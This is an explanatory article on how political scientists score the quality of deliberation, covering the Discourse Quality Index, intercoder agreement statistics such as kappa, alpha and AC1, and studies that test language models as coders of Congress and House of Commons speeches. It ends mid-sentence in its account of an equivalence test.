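# How reliably language models code the quality of political deliberation

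## What deliberative quality is and how people and models score it

Deliberative democracy is a family of political theories that tie the legitimacy of a decision to the discussion that comes before it. Voting adds up preferences that people already hold, but deliberative theorists also want politicians and citizens to give reasons for what they propose, listen to those who disagree, treat them with respect, and change position when the other side has the better argument. Deliberative quality is how far a speech, a comment or a whole discussion meets these norms. Political scientists have tried to measure it since the late 1990s, mostly by training people to score transcripts against written definitions. More recently they have used large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for the same task.

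Theorists had claimed that good discussion leads to better-informed preferences and more legitimate decisions, while critics doubted that it leads to just decisions. Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues (2003), in *Measuring Political Deliberation*, wanted to test such claims with evidence, so they needed a way to measure the quality of deliberation. Such a measure lets researchers test whether better debates end in different policies, or whether closed committee rooms produce better debate than open chambers. They criticized two earlier attempts, including a study of abortion coverage in two German newspapers, for not testing reliability. Their own method is slow, and Bosley (2024), in *Towards Qualitative Measurement at Scale*, notes that a single debate can take several weeks to code and estimates that expert coding costs about $10 a speech. This time and expense are the practical reason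 for trying models.

### The Discourse Quality Index

Steenbergen and colleagues based the Discourse Quality Index (DQI) on norms from the discourse ethics of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. He holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it may affect accepts its consequences, and that people find such norms by giving and criticising reasons. Habermas also requires speakers to be sincere, but the DQI has no indicator for sincerity because coders cannot observe whether speakers mean what they say.

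The unit of analysis is a speech, which is what one person says at one point in a debate. A member who speaks three times gives three speeches, and an interruption also counts as a speech. Coders first look for a demand, meaning a proposal on what decision should or should not be made, and score only the parts of a speech that contain one. They do not score clarifying questions or off-topic remarks. In the test case, a House of Commons debate on women's issues that lasted about five hours in February 1998, the two coders found 56 speeches with a demand and scored each on seven indicators.

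| Indicator | Scale points |
|---|---|
| Participation | 0: the speaker complains of an interruption, or a formal decision cuts the speech off; 1: normal participation |
| Level of justification | 0: no reason; 1: a reason with no link to the demand, or only illustrations; 2: one complete link between demand and reason; 3: at least two complete justifications, for the same demand or for different ones |
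| Content of justification | 0: mentions the interests of a group or constituency; 1: neutral; 2a: appeals to the common good as the greatest good for the greatest number; 2b: appeals to the common good as help for the least advantaged |
| Respect for the groups a policy would help | 0: only negative statements; 1: no explicit statement either way; 2: at least one positive statement |
| Respect for others' demands | The same three points |
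| Respect for counterarguments | 0: ignores them; 1: acknowledges but degrades them; 2: acknowledges them neutrally; 3: acknowledges and values them |
| Constructive politics | 0: holds to a position; 1: offers a compromise that belongs on another agenda; 2: offers a compromise that fits the current agenda |

Coders can give the same speech 0, 2a and 2b for content, because people often mention a group and the common good together. For respect for groups and respect for counterarguments, they give the top code if the speech contains one positive remark, even if it also contains negative ones. They leave out respect for demands when there is only one demand on the agenda and the speaker supports it, and respect for counterarguments when nobody has raised one and the speaker does not anticipate any.

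To get a single number, Steenbergen and colleagues added up the indicators that rose and fell together. For the Commons debate, these were level of justification, respect for groups, and a yes-or-no mark for any appeal to the common good, which gives a maximum of 6. They left out respect for demands because it moved in the opposite direction. Bächtiger and Lindell point out that research on deliberation has never produced threshold values for high and low quality, so one can conclude little more from a 5 than that it is better than a 4 from the same study. The scales also vary. Bosley works with a version that has a fifth level of justification, for arguments made in depth, so a 3 on that scale is not equivalent to a 3 in the table above.

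### One speech, scored

Suppose a city assembly is debating a daily charge on cars that enter the centre. A member called Okafor has asked the assembly to drop the plan, because night-shift workers have no buses. Another member replies:

> "We should bring in the charge. It will take cars off the road, and that means cleaner air for the whole city. Ms Okafor spoke about the night workers, who keep this place running while the rest of us sleep. I understand her concern, though people did get to work before there were cars. Let's exempt anyone who drives in after midnight."

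The reply holds two demands, the charge and the exemption, so coders score it. Participation is 1, as nobody interrupts. Constructive politics is 2, because the exemption is a compromise within the plan under debate. (Had the member offered more night buses, and had the bus budget been the business of another session, the code would be 1.)

Level of justification is harder to score. The argument for the charge has one complete link, from fewer cars to cleaner air, which earns a 2. The member gives no explicit reason for the exemption, but a coder could infer that night workers cannot avoid driving, so the charge would punish them without changing what they do. The DQI allows unspoken links when the coder has no reasonable doubt that everyone in the debate understands them. A coder who accepts this link counts two complete justifications and gives a 3. Steenbergen's two coders also disagreed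 more often on this indicator than on any other.

For content, both coders would record a group (0) and an appeal to the whole city (2a). One of them might add 2b if they count night workers among the least advantaged, which fits some cleaners but not some surgeons. Respect for groups scores 2 if the coder takes the group to be the night workers, whom the member praises. It scores 1 if the coder takes the charge as the policy and the city's residents as the people it would help. Respect for Okafor's demand scores 1 because the member is neither warm nor rude about it, unless the coder hears the line about life before cars as sarcasm, which the Commons coders treated as disrespect.

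The code for respect for counterarguments depends here on how the coder reads "I understand her concern". If it is a positive remark, the code is 3, regardless of the jibe that follows. If it is a neutral acknowledgement, which is how the Commons coders read "I hear what the hon. Lady says", the jibe makes the code 1. Two careful coders can therefore differ by two points on a four-point scale.

The total score can hide such disagreements. For example, one coder might give 2 for level, 1 for the common good and 2 for groups, while another gives 3, 1 and 1. Both totals are 5, even though the coders disagree on two of the three parts.

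### Schemes for group discussion and online comments

The DQI suits formal debate, where members make and answer proposals. In *Measuring Deliberation's Content*, Stromer-Galley (2007) needed a different scheme for recorded online discussions in which Pittsburgh residents talked about closing half-empty schools. Her unit is the thought, an utterance that expresses an idea on a topic. When a participant uses one turn to greet the group, back two of the options for the schools, report trouble hearing and say thanks, the coder splits the turn into four thoughts, and only the second concerns the schools.

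Stromer-Galley codes six elements: reasoned opinion, use of sources, disagreement, equality, staying on topic, and engagement with other participants. Disagreement counts as a mark of quality because it indicates that different views are present. Equality depends on how often and how much each person speaks, so it can be coded only for the group. Her test for reasons is looser than the DQI's. Any elaboration of an opinion counts, including a story or a definition, and coders do not judge its quality or accuracy. An opinion backed only by an anecdote would count as reasoned in her scheme but get a 1 for level of justification on the DQI. Her coders also listened to the audio while they read, because tone of voice often settled how to code a thought, and a model that receives only a transcript lacks this information.

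For comments under news videos, Stolwijk, Boukes and colleagues (2025), in *Can we use automated approaches to measure the quality*, worked with 3,862 hand-coded comments from YouTube and Twitter and four concepts. The short prompts in their supplement, *Automatedly Measuring Deliberative Quality*, define them roughly as follows:

- Interactivity: the comment acknowledges or responds to another user, and does more than insult.
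- Rationality: it contains background, evidence or reasoning. The wording leaves open whether one of these is enough.
- Incivility: it contains name-calling, sarcasm, vulgarity, threats, words in capitals and the like.
- Diversity: the coder labels the comment liberal, neutral or conservative in the American sense. The mix of labels then describes the comment section.

Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues (2025) group the field's norms under rationality, interactivity, equality and civility in *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes*. The DQI measures little of equality because its participation indicator records only interruptions. Steenbergen and colleagues concede that outside parliaments, getting to speak at all is the bigger hurdle. "Rationality" in one scheme and "level of justification" in another are different targets, so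 a model that does well on one may do badly on the other.

### How a model coder works

A language model produces text one piece, or token, at a time. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) compares this to logistic regression with thousands of predictors that nobody specified by hand. To use the model as a coder, a researcher writes the input, called the prompt, so that a score is the likely continuation.

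Bosley's prompt for scoring speeches in the US Congress has eight parts, in this order: a statement that the model is an expert political scientist, the theory behind the DQI, the codebook (the written definitions and scale points), the answer format, example speeches with their scores, the speeches that came just before, the speech to score, and instructions on how to reason. The preceding speeches are needed to score an indicator such as respect for counterarguments, because without Okafor's objection nobody could tell whether the reply ignores it. Bosley includes up to four of them but only the first 500 characters of each, and only the first 3,000 characters of the speech to score, or about 500 words. The prompt therefore leaves out a compromise that a member offers at the end of a long speech. Stolwijk's short prompts contain only the comment, so the model has to infer from the wording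 whether the comment answers someone.

The model returns its answer in JSON, a format that other software can process. For each indicator, Bosley asks for a brief written rationale and then a number. The rationale comes first because the model generates each token from the ones before it, so the rationale can influence the score. Researchers can also read the rationale when a score looks odd, though it may not accurately describe how the model arrived at the number. The format Bosley prints has no entry for "not applicable", a judgement that human coders have to make before they score two of the indicators.

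A zero-shot prompt contains definitions but no scored examples, while a few-shot prompt includes a few. Examples can clarify what definitions leave vague, such as whether "I understand her concern" counts as praise. They lengthen the prompt without changing the model. Bosley tried 0, 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 examples, drawn at random from speeches that experts had coded, and set aside a fifth of the speeches for testing. Fang and colleagues insist on keeping test speeches out of the examples, because any overlap inflates the apparent accuracy.

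The same prompt can give different scores on different runs. How much they vary depends largely on the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities before the software picks a token. If the model's raw score for token *k* is $z_k$ and the temperature is $T$, the probability of that token is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the model gives the invented speech a 2 for level of justification with probability 0.6 and a 3 with probability 0.4. At 0.7, which is Bosley's setting, the probability of a 2 rises to about 0.64. Close to 0 it rises to nearly 1, so the model returns a 2 almost every time and the output no longer shows that the case was close. Researchers can see this by repeated sampling, which means coding the same speech many times at a higher temperature and looking at how the scores divide. Even a temperature of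 0 does not quite guarantee identical answers. Fang and colleagues mention small differences caused by server scheduling, and companies can change a hosted model without notice.

### Single models, ensembles and agents that confer

Each of Bosley's scores comes from one prompted model. An ensemble uses several models to score the same text separately and combines the results by a rule such as the mean or median. In *From DQI to C-DQI*, Shizgal, Keinan and colleagues (2026) built one for 100 committee transcripts from the Knesset, the Israeli parliament. They cut each transcript into segments of up to 1,500 words and had six models score every segment on every category of a codebook, without giving any model another's answers. They then averaged the scores over segments, then categories, then models to get one number per meeting. Scoring segments also changed the unit of analysis. The median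 turn in these meetings is ten words long and a segment holds about fifty turns, so a score for respect describes a stretch of conversation among many people, and one abusive member may barely affect it.

Other ensembles are smaller. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) uses three models, which independently apply the DQI to debates that one of them generated. Liu's bachelor's thesis, *Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models* (2026), uses four models to score House of Commons debates on three DQI dimensions.

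Agents that confer work differently, because the output of one goes into the prompt of another. Kim and Mitchell (2026), in *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, built such a pipeline for texts from education, law, sociology and medicine:

1. A model extracts the passages that might fit a code.
2. Two model coders independently mark the code as present, absent or undecidable, and justify the choice.
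3. Where they conflict, they exchange arguments for up to three rounds.
4. If they come to agree, they write a new rule for similar cases. If they do not, the case stays on record as a disagreement.
5. Both code the whole dataset again with the new rules in the prompt.

Some systems assign agents separate roles. *Disagreement as Data* (2026) describes coders, reviewers and adjudicators who work toward a consensus, a process modelled on human practice. Steenbergen's two coders scored the Commons debate separately, then discussed each disagreement until they agreed on a code. They calculated their agreement from the separate scores, since coders who have just settled their differences will naturally agree. Agreement between agents should likewise be calculated from scores given before they confer.

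The word "agent" does not reliably indicate which of these designs a study used. Shizgal and colleagues describe a move toward language models as "evaluative agents" and cite Bosley as an example, but Bosley's coder is a single prompted model, and Shizgal and colleagues' own system is an ensemble. A more useful test is whether any model receives what another has written.

### Reliability and validity

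Reliability is how far repeated or independent coding of the same text gives the same score, and validity is how far that score measures what it is meant to measure. A score can be reliable without being valid. In the House of Commons, for example, any two coders could agree on whether a member says "the honourable Lady", so a politeness score based on that phrase would be highly reliable. But it would be a poor measure of respect, because the customs of the House require the phrase and members use it even for people they despise. Steenbergen and colleagues warn against reading respect into such formulas for this reason.

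Researchers sometimes have to trade precision for agreement between coders. The DQI counts a speech as respectful toward a group if it contains even one positive remark about that group. Weighing positive remarks against negative ones would be more precise. Steenbergen and colleagues knew this but kept the cruder rule because coders had trouble agreeing on the subtle cases.

Model coders can be very consistent and still wrong. In Kim and Mitchell's pipeline, the two model coders agreed with each other above 0.85 on Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, for every label in every dataset. Measured against the existing human labels, their F1 score averaged 0.68 and was 0.31 for the worst label. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a coder applies a code wrongly or misses a case. Kappa and F1 have different scales, so the gap between 0.85 and 0.68 can't be interpreted directly,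 but coders that nearly always agree on a label and score 0.31 on it are clearly making the same mistakes. Both coders were copies of GPT-4o mini, which makes shared mistakes likely. Shizgal and colleagues chose six models from different developers partly to avoid this, and they still caution that agreement among models does not establish validity.

The human labels in such a test are also only people's judgments. If the experts and the model both take "I understand her concern" as praise, their agreement shows that the model reads the phrase as the experts do, but not whether the phrase expressed any respect for Okafor's argument.

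## How well human coders agree, and what the agreement statistics show

Whether 75% agreement between a model and a human coder is good depends on how often two human coders agree. Human coders almost always agree on some indicators in the Discourse Quality Index (DQI) but have trouble agreeing on others. The measured agreement also depends on the statistic, since the same set of codes can score close to 1 on one measure and close to 0 on another.

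### The first test of the DQI

Jürg Steiner and Marco Steenbergen, two of the DQI's four inventors, coded the Commons debate themselves. Each made nine judgments on each of the 56 speeches, because content of justification can take up to three codes. Steenbergen and colleagues report that the two agreed on 461 of the 504 judgments, or 91.5%. This is percent agreement:

$$p_o = \frac{\text{number of matching codes}}{\text{number of codes compared}}$$

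The figure slightly overstates how well the coders agree. No speaker complained of an interruption or offered a compromise, and every speech mentioned some group, so the coders had nothing to disagree about in a third of their judgments. Without those 168 judgments, agreement falls to 293 out of 336, or 87%.

Some of the remaining matches are luck. Two coders who each give most speeches a 1 will often match even if neither reads carefully. Cohen's kappa, which UCSB Research Data Services' *Intro to Intercoder Reliability* (2025) lists among the most popular measures for two coders, corrects for this:

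$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k a_k b_k$$

Here $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the shares of texts to which coders A and B give code *k*, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if they assigned codes at random in those proportions. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it equals $p_e$, and negative when it is lower. If both coders give every text the same code, $p_e$ is 1 and kappa is undefined.

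Plain kappa treats codes as unordered categories, so a 0 against a 3 counts as no worse than a 2 against a 3. Weighted kappa takes the distance into account:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{j,k} w_{jk}\, o_{jk}}{\sum_{j,k} w_{jk}\, a_j b_k}$$

The term $o_{jk}$ is the share of texts that A codes *j* and B codes *k*. With linear weights, $w_{jk} = |j-k|$. With quadratic weights, $w_{jk} = (j-k)^2$, so a two-point gap costs four times as much as a one-point gap. Steenbergen and colleagues used plain kappa:

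| Judgment | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 100 | no value |
| Level of justification | 73.2 | 0.62 |
| Content: group interests | 100 | no value |
| Content: appeal to the common good, and which kind | 87.5 | 0.78 |
| Content: a second appeal to the common good | 96.4 | 0.84 |
| Respect for groups | 87.5 | 0.75 |
| Respect for others' demands | 89.3 | 0.84 |
| Respect for counterarguments | 89.3 | 0.56 |
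| Constructive politics | 100 | no value |

They described these values with the labels of Landis and Koch (1977), which are still customary. Kappa up to 0.20 is slight agreement, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. Landis and Koch admitted that the divisions were arbitrary. The communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff is stricter with his own statistic, alpha, and asks for at least 0.80, or 0.667 for tentative conclusions. The kappas in the table for level of justification and respect for counterarguments fall below even his lower threshold.

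Level of justification accounts for 15 of the 43 disagreements. Respect for counterarguments accounts for only six, but its 89% agreement comes almost entirely from the 46 speeches in which neither coder found a counterargument. In five of the other ten speeches, only one coder found a counterargument. Both found one in the remaining five, and they gave different codes in one of those. The coders therefore disagreed mostly about whether there was a counterargument at all, rather than how respectfully the speaker treated it. With so few cases, the kappa is also very uncertain. Its standard error is 0.17, so a rough 95% interval runs from 0.23 to 0.89.

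Steenbergen and colleagues also give an "alpha" for some indicators, such as 0.83 for level of justification. It equals $2\rho/(1+\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the rank correlation between the two coders, and is not Krippendorff's alpha. A rank correlation is unaffected by a constant gap between the coders' scores, so if one coder had scored every speech exactly one point below the other, this alpha would still be 1.

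### What training achieves

Stromer-Galley got higher figures after much more preparation. Her two coders spent nearly two months developing the codebook and practising with it, and amended it several times along the way. They then did nine more rounds of practice before she measured their agreement on 3 of the 23 discussion groups, which she picked at random. They first had to split each turn into thoughts, and their results on this step correlated at 0.86. For the codes themselves, kappa was:

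- 0.86 for whether a speaker elaborates on an opinion
- 0.82 to 0.87 for the four types of source
- 0.75 to 0.93 for the topic
- 0.97 for whether a turn starts a new topic, continues the speaker's own earlier thought or responds to someone else

In training, the coders had the most trouble with disagreement, questions and metatalk, which is talk about the discussion itself, such as pointing out that the group seems to agree. People often disagree indirectly, by saying "well" or "yes, but", and coders have to judge whether a question is rhetorical. The coders still reached a kappa of 1.0 on metatalk. Stromer-Galley gives no separate figures for disagreement and questions.

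Where the codebook had no rule, she told the coders to imagine themselves in the discussion and rely on their own interpretation. The advice is sensible, but it makes the high kappas harder to interpret. After two months of working together, two coders may interpret a remark the same way for reasons they never wrote down. A newcomer with only the codebook would then agree with them less, and a language model usually has only the codebook too.

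Later projects adapted the DQI for citizens, with mixed results. A team that coded 2,335 claims and proposals from forums on broadband access in Kansas met for more than a month and reached kappas of 0.90 for justification, 0.89 for constructive politics, 0.84 for considering trade-offs, 0.82 for interactivity and 0.75 for the common good. It dropped a code for storytelling because after several trials the coders still could not agree well enough on it. Justification seems much easier to code here than in the Commons, possibly because only 26 of the claims reached the top level, so coders rarely had to decide whether a second justification was complete.

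In a Finnish citizen forum on nuclear power, level of justification was again the hardest indicator to code. Coders agreed on 75% of 84 test speeches for this indicator, 82% for whether speakers take up others' arguments, 93% for content and 96% for respect. The last two figures are less impressive because, across the forum, 90% of demands were neutral in content and 94% showed no explicit disrespect. A coder who always chose the most common code would have matched almost as often.

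Online comments seem even harder to code consistently. In *Automatedly Measuring Deliberative Quality*, human coders agreed on rationality for 70% of comments, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.23. *Textual indicators of deliberative dialogue* systematically reviews 67 studies of online dialogue and rates the reliability of their 123 measures as "mid-low".

### A coder that always gives the same score

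A model that gives every speech the commonest code can look accurate on lopsided data, so it is a useful test of the statistics. Two more of them need defining first. Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement. $D_e$ is the disagreement one would expect after putting all the codes from both coders in one pot and drawing them out in random pairs. With two coders and unordered codes, $D_o$ is the share of texts on which they differ, and

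$$D_e = 1 - \sum_k \frac{n_k(n_k-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of codes in the pot and $n_k$ is the number of times code *k* appears there. For ordered scales, alpha can weight disagreements by their distance. *Qualitative Analysis*, a guide to such coefficients, calls it the most general of them because it also handles more than two coders and missing codes.

Gwet's AC1, named after the statistician Kilem Gwet, has the same form as kappa but a different term for chance:

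$$AC_1 = \frac{p_o - p_g}{1 - p_g}, \qquad p_g = \frac{1}{q-1}\sum_k \pi_k(1-\pi_k)$$

Here $q$ is the number of codes available and $\pi_k$ is the share of code *k*, averaged over the two coders.

Suppose a human scores 100 speeches for respect on a scale from 0 to 2 and gives 90 a 1, five a 0 and five a 2. A model gives every speech a 1. It matches the human on 90 speeches and is one point off on the other ten, so percent agreement is 90% and the mean absolute error (the average distance between the scores) is 0.10.

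For kappa, the expected agreement is $0.90 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 0 + 0.05 \times 0 = 0.90$, which equals the observed agreement, so kappa is 0. For alpha, 190 of the 200 pooled codes are 1s and $D_e$ is about 0.097, so alpha is $1 - 0.10/0.097$, or about −0.03. For AC1, the averaged shares are 0.025, 0.95 and 0.025, so $p_g$ is about 0.048 and AC1 is about 0.89.

A second hypothetical model finds all ten unusual speeches but wrongly gives five ordinary ones a 0 and another five a 2. Like the first, it makes ten one-point mistakes.

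| Statistic | Model that always gives a 1 | Model that finds every 0 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Mean absolute error | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.63 |
| Weighted kappa (linear) | 0 | 0.64 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (nominal) | −0.03 | 0.63 |
| Gwet's AC1 (unweighted) | 0.89 | 0.88 |

The second model is useful for finding disrespectful speeches, even though half of those it flags are false alarms. Its kappa and alpha are clearly higher than the first model's. AC1 is slightly higher for the first model, which is useless for finding these speeches.

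### The kappa paradox

Defenders of AC1 point instead to the kappa paradox, in which kappa can be close to zero despite high agreement because one code dominates. Suppose two coders choose between two codes and agree on 90 of 100 speeches. If each coder uses both codes equally often, kappa is 0.80. If each uses the first code for 95 speeches and the second for 5, kappa is −0.05.

Their explanation is that kappa overestimates how often coders agree by chance. It calculates chance agreement as if coders guessed on every speech, when most speeches in a lopsided dataset may be easy to code. Gwet instead calculates it by multiplying the probability that a coder guesses by the probability that a guess produces a match, $1/q$. He estimates how often coders guess from how evenly they spread their codes, as $\sum_k \pi_k(1-\pi_k)$ divided by its largest possible value, $1 - 1/q$. When nearly all the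 codes are the same, this estimate is close to zero, so AC1 stays near the percent agreement.

Liu switched to AC1 for this reason. The registered plan for the thesis had named weighted kappa as the main statistic, with AC1 as a safeguard against the paradox. For respect for groups, about 90% of codes fell on the middle point, and the two human coders got a weighted kappa of 0.25 but a weighted AC1 of 0.94. By Landis and Koch's labels, agreement on the same codes is fair using kappa and almost perfect using AC1.

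Critics reply that the distribution of codes is poor evidence about guessing. Most codes may be 1s because the speeches really are alike, or because the coders enter a 1 whenever they are unsure. If there were only two codes, and two people who hadn't read the speeches each assigned 1s at random 95% of the time, they would agree on about 90% of speeches. Their AC1 would be about 0.90, and their kappa would be 0. On this view, a low kappa on lopsided data correctly indicates that there are too few unusual speeches to show whether the coders can recognise them, and the remedy is to collect more of those speeches. Landis and Koch's labels also don't carry over to AC1, because they were designed for kappa, on which chance agreement scores 0.

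The critics have the better argument when it comes to judging a model. Liu's version of AC1 uses linear weights, which on a three-point scale give half credit when two ratings differ by one point. With these weights, the model in the example above that always gives a 1 scores about 0.95, slightly higher than the 0.94 for Liu's two human coders. The coders' score therefore doesn't show that they could tell respectful speeches from ordinary ones, though they may well have been able to.

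Kappa alone is not enough either, since a few rare cases can change it a lot. In the Commons debate, the coders' judgments of whether a speech had a counterargument to code give a kappa of 0.62 and an AC1 of 0.88. The counts are more informative, because they show that the coders agreed on five of the ten speeches in which at least one of them found a counterargument. Readers can check such counts if researchers publish the full table of one coder's codes against the other's.

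### Whether disagreement is error

Disagreement lowers the score on all of these statistics, and coding manuals usually treat it as a shortfall too. For UCSB Research Data Services, high reliability suggests that an analysis is systematic and "not merely subjective". *Coding coherence relations* (Spooren and Degand, 2010) describes a poor kappa from coding how one piece of text relates to another, for example as its cause. DQI coders do something similar when they look for the link between a reason and a demand. One of Spooren and Degand's remedies is to have two people code the material and discuss their differences, as Steenbergen and Steiner did.

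Romberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* that judgments of argument quality are unavoidably subjective, so the same argument can have several valid assessments. Perspectivists keep each person's code instead of merging the codes into one by vote or discussion, and they want to know who the coders were. For example, the invented speech includes the remark that people got to work before there were cars. If night-shift workers consistently hear contempt in it and office workers hear a mild joke, a panel made up mostly of office workers will record no disrespect, and the final dataset will not show that the night-shift workers heard it differently.

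Each view fits some cases. A coder who overlooks the exemption at the end of that speech has made a mistake and would presumably accept the correction. But when Liu's two coders rated counterarguments, one gave the top code to 47.5% of speeches and the other to 1%. Liu considers both readings defensible and attributes the gap to the codebook's wording. A clearer rule would increase agreement, but whoever writes it has to decide what counts as engaging with an opponent, and deliberative theorists may disagree about that too.

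Researchers can partly separate these causes by asking the same people to code the same speeches again some weeks later. Coders should repeat their settled readings but mostly not the same slips. If the stable differences between coders also follow a trait such as their party or job, that is evidence that perspective contributes to the disagreement. Agreement after discussion is weaker evidence that a disagreement was noise, particularly when the coders designed the codebook together.

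The two views lead to different tests of a model. If disagreement is noise, researchers should compare the model with the codes the humans settled on after discussion, and use the humans' agreement before discussion to judge how hard the task is. A model may then match the settled codes more often than the two humans matched each other. This is less impressive than it sounds, because discussion has removed mistakes from the settled codes, while both humans' mistakes lower their agreement with each other.

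If coders disagree because their perspectives differ, researchers should compare the model with each coder or group of coders separately, and check whether its repeated scores vary on the same speeches that coders disagree about. A model that matches the majority on 90% of speeches could still miss every remark that only a minority finds insulting. To detect this, researchers need the individual codes and some information about who gave them, and a dataset that keeps only the consensus has neither.

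## Tests against human codes of parliamentary speeches

Two studies have compared DQI codes from language models with human codes of the same parliamentary speeches. Bosley used existing expert codes of speeches in the US Congress, and Liu collected new codes for debates in the House of Commons. Each study concludes that models code about as well as people on most of what it tested. Both conclusions depend heavily on how the researcher defined human performance.

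### Speeches in the US Congress

For the 2024 draft, Bosley matched about 1,000 speeches from the Congresses of 1989–91 and 1995–97 with experts' DQI codes. The speeches come from several dozen debates on subjects such as health care, abortion and guns. Bosley tried eight model set-ups but focuses on three models that are now old: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek Coder 2. Bosley reports the mean absolute error across all seven indicators and about 200 test speeches.

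With no scored examples in the prompt, GPT-4o had an error of about 0.67 and the other two just under 1. The lowest error with 25 examples was about 0.43. Bosley attributes this result to DeepSeek Coder 2 in the text, but in the draft's summary table it belongs to a variant prompted to reason step by step, and the ordinary version has an error of 0.48. GPT-4o reached 0.46 with 50 examples. At their best settings, the models matched the expert's score exactly for 54% to 68% of codes.

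The averages hide large differences between indicators:

- **Participation:** the error was close to 0 for every model, with or without examples. This is an easy indicator, since members of Congress can nearly always speak normally.
- **Level and content of justification:** the first five examples helped, but adding more made DeepSeek worse on level and GPT-4o worse on content.
- **Respect for counterarguments:** DeepSeek was still about 0.9 points off with around 20 examples.
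- **Constructive politics:** the error fell below 0.5 for all three models at 25 examples.

Coding the test speeches once with GPT-4o and 100 examples cost about $70, or 35 cents a speech. Bosley estimates that an expert would cost $10 a speech.

The version Bosley published in October 2025 used newer models from OpenAI and Google and up to 50 examples. The pattern was similar, with large gains from the first few examples and little improvement after 25 to 50. Bosley describes the models as "comparable to human annotators based on standard reliability metrics" and adds that some indicators still need work.

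### Why an error of 1 is not good coding

The 2024 draft has no chance-corrected statistic, so Bosley converts average error into an approximate reliability to compare it with human performance. Earlier research typically reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.7 to 0.8 for the DQI. Bosley reasons that the largest possible error on a scale from 0 to 4 is 4, so an error of 2 corresponds roughly to a reliability of 0.5 and an error of 1 to roughly 0.75. By this reasoning, a model with an average error below 1 would be better than a good human coder.

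Only two of the seven indicators in Bosley's prompt run from 0 to 4. Participation runs from 0 to 1, so an average error of 1 there means that every code is wrong.

The bigger problem is comparing the error with the largest possible error, which is usually much larger than the disagreement expected by chance, the baseline alpha uses. In *“Benchmarking” Deliberative Quality across Sites*, Bächtiger and Lindell report that 24% of speech in coded parliamentary debates is disrespectful and 12% explicitly respectful. If the remaining 64% is neutral, a program that codes everything as neutral has an average error of 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 2. Two people who assigned codes at random in those proportions would differ by 0.58 on average. An average error of 1 would therefore be far worse than guessing, and chance-corrected agreement with linear weights would be $1 - 1/0.58$, or about −0.7.

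Bosley's conversion works in a special case that DQI codes seldom fit. If the codes are spread fairly evenly over five points and every mistake is exactly one point, alpha with squared distances is near 0.75.

The errors of 0.43 to 0.48 therefore don't show whether the models code as well as people. Judging these errors requires comparing them with the error of a program that gives every test speech the most common score. Without that figure, even the gain from examples is hard to interpret, because a model may learn from them what a good justification looks like, but it also sees which scores are common and can lower its error just by giving those scores more often.

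### Codes that the models may have seen

Bosley found the expert codes in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, because the University of Bern page that held them had gone offline. The speeches are also public. Companies train language models on web text, so a model may have already seen both the speeches and the expert codes, and some of its agreement with the experts could come from memorization.

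There are reasons to doubt that memorization explains much of the models' performance. Bosley had to join the codes to the speeches by hand, so a model would have had to learn from separate sources which codes belonged to which speeches. A model that had memorized the codes well would need no examples, yet two of the three main models did poorly without examples. *GPT as a Measurement Tool* reports results on more than 1,000 human-coded tasks and finds that GPT models do not rely on having seen the data. This makes memorization less likely here too, but it can't rule out a problem with one particular dataset.

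Liu's test avoids this problem because people coded the Commons contributions for the thesis, and Liu had not published their codes when the models ran. The debates themselves may still have been in the models' training data, so Liu also compared results on older and newer contributions. The ensemble matched Liu's score exactly for 57.7% of codes on contributions from 2020 to 2024 and 58.0% on those from 2025. Some of the models' training data may extend into 2025, which weakens the comparison, but training on a debate wouldn't have given the models Liu's scores for it.

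### Contributions in the House of Commons

Liu, then a bachelor's student at Delft University of Technology, took 200 contributions of 20 to 200 words from debates on public safety. They cover policing, emergency services, surveillance and terrorism, with 50 on each. Liu and a trained collaborator coded all of them independently after two practice sessions. They used three indicators:

- level of justification, from 0 to 3
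- respect for groups, from 0 to 2
- counterarguments, where 0 means no engagement, 1 means that the speaker names an opposing position but dismisses it, and 2 means that the speaker engages with its reasons

The ensemble consists of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. It scores one indicator at a time:

1. A model turns the codebook entry into five to seven evaluation steps.
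2. Each of the four models gets the entry, the steps and the contribution, then writes a short rationale followed by a score. The prompt tells it to pick the lower score if it is torn between two neighbouring ones.
3. Each model does this five times at a temperature of 0.7, and the median becomes its score.
4. The ensemble's score is the median of the four medians. Ties between neighbouring scores go to the lower one.

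This came to about 12,000 calls. Unlike Bosley's, the prompt includes no earlier speeches, which matters most for counterarguments.

Liu reports these agreement figures, with Gwet's AC1 first and weighted kappa in brackets:

| Pair of coders | Level of justification | Respect for groups | Counterarguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and the collaborator | 0.78 (0.12) | 0.94 (0.25) | 0.48 (0.05) |
| Ensemble and Liu | 0.74 (0.10) | 0.89 (0.23) | 0.48 (0.10) |
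| Ensemble and the collaborator | 0.87 (0.57) | 0.93 (0.40) | 0.76 (0.17) |

### The equivalence test

Liu wanted to know whether the ensemble could replace a human coder. An ordinary significance test is a poor way to find out, because a small study can miss a real difference. An equivalence test instead requires the researcher to state beforehand how large a difference would be acceptable, then checks whether the whole confidence interval stays within that limit. Liu set the limit at 0.10 and tested

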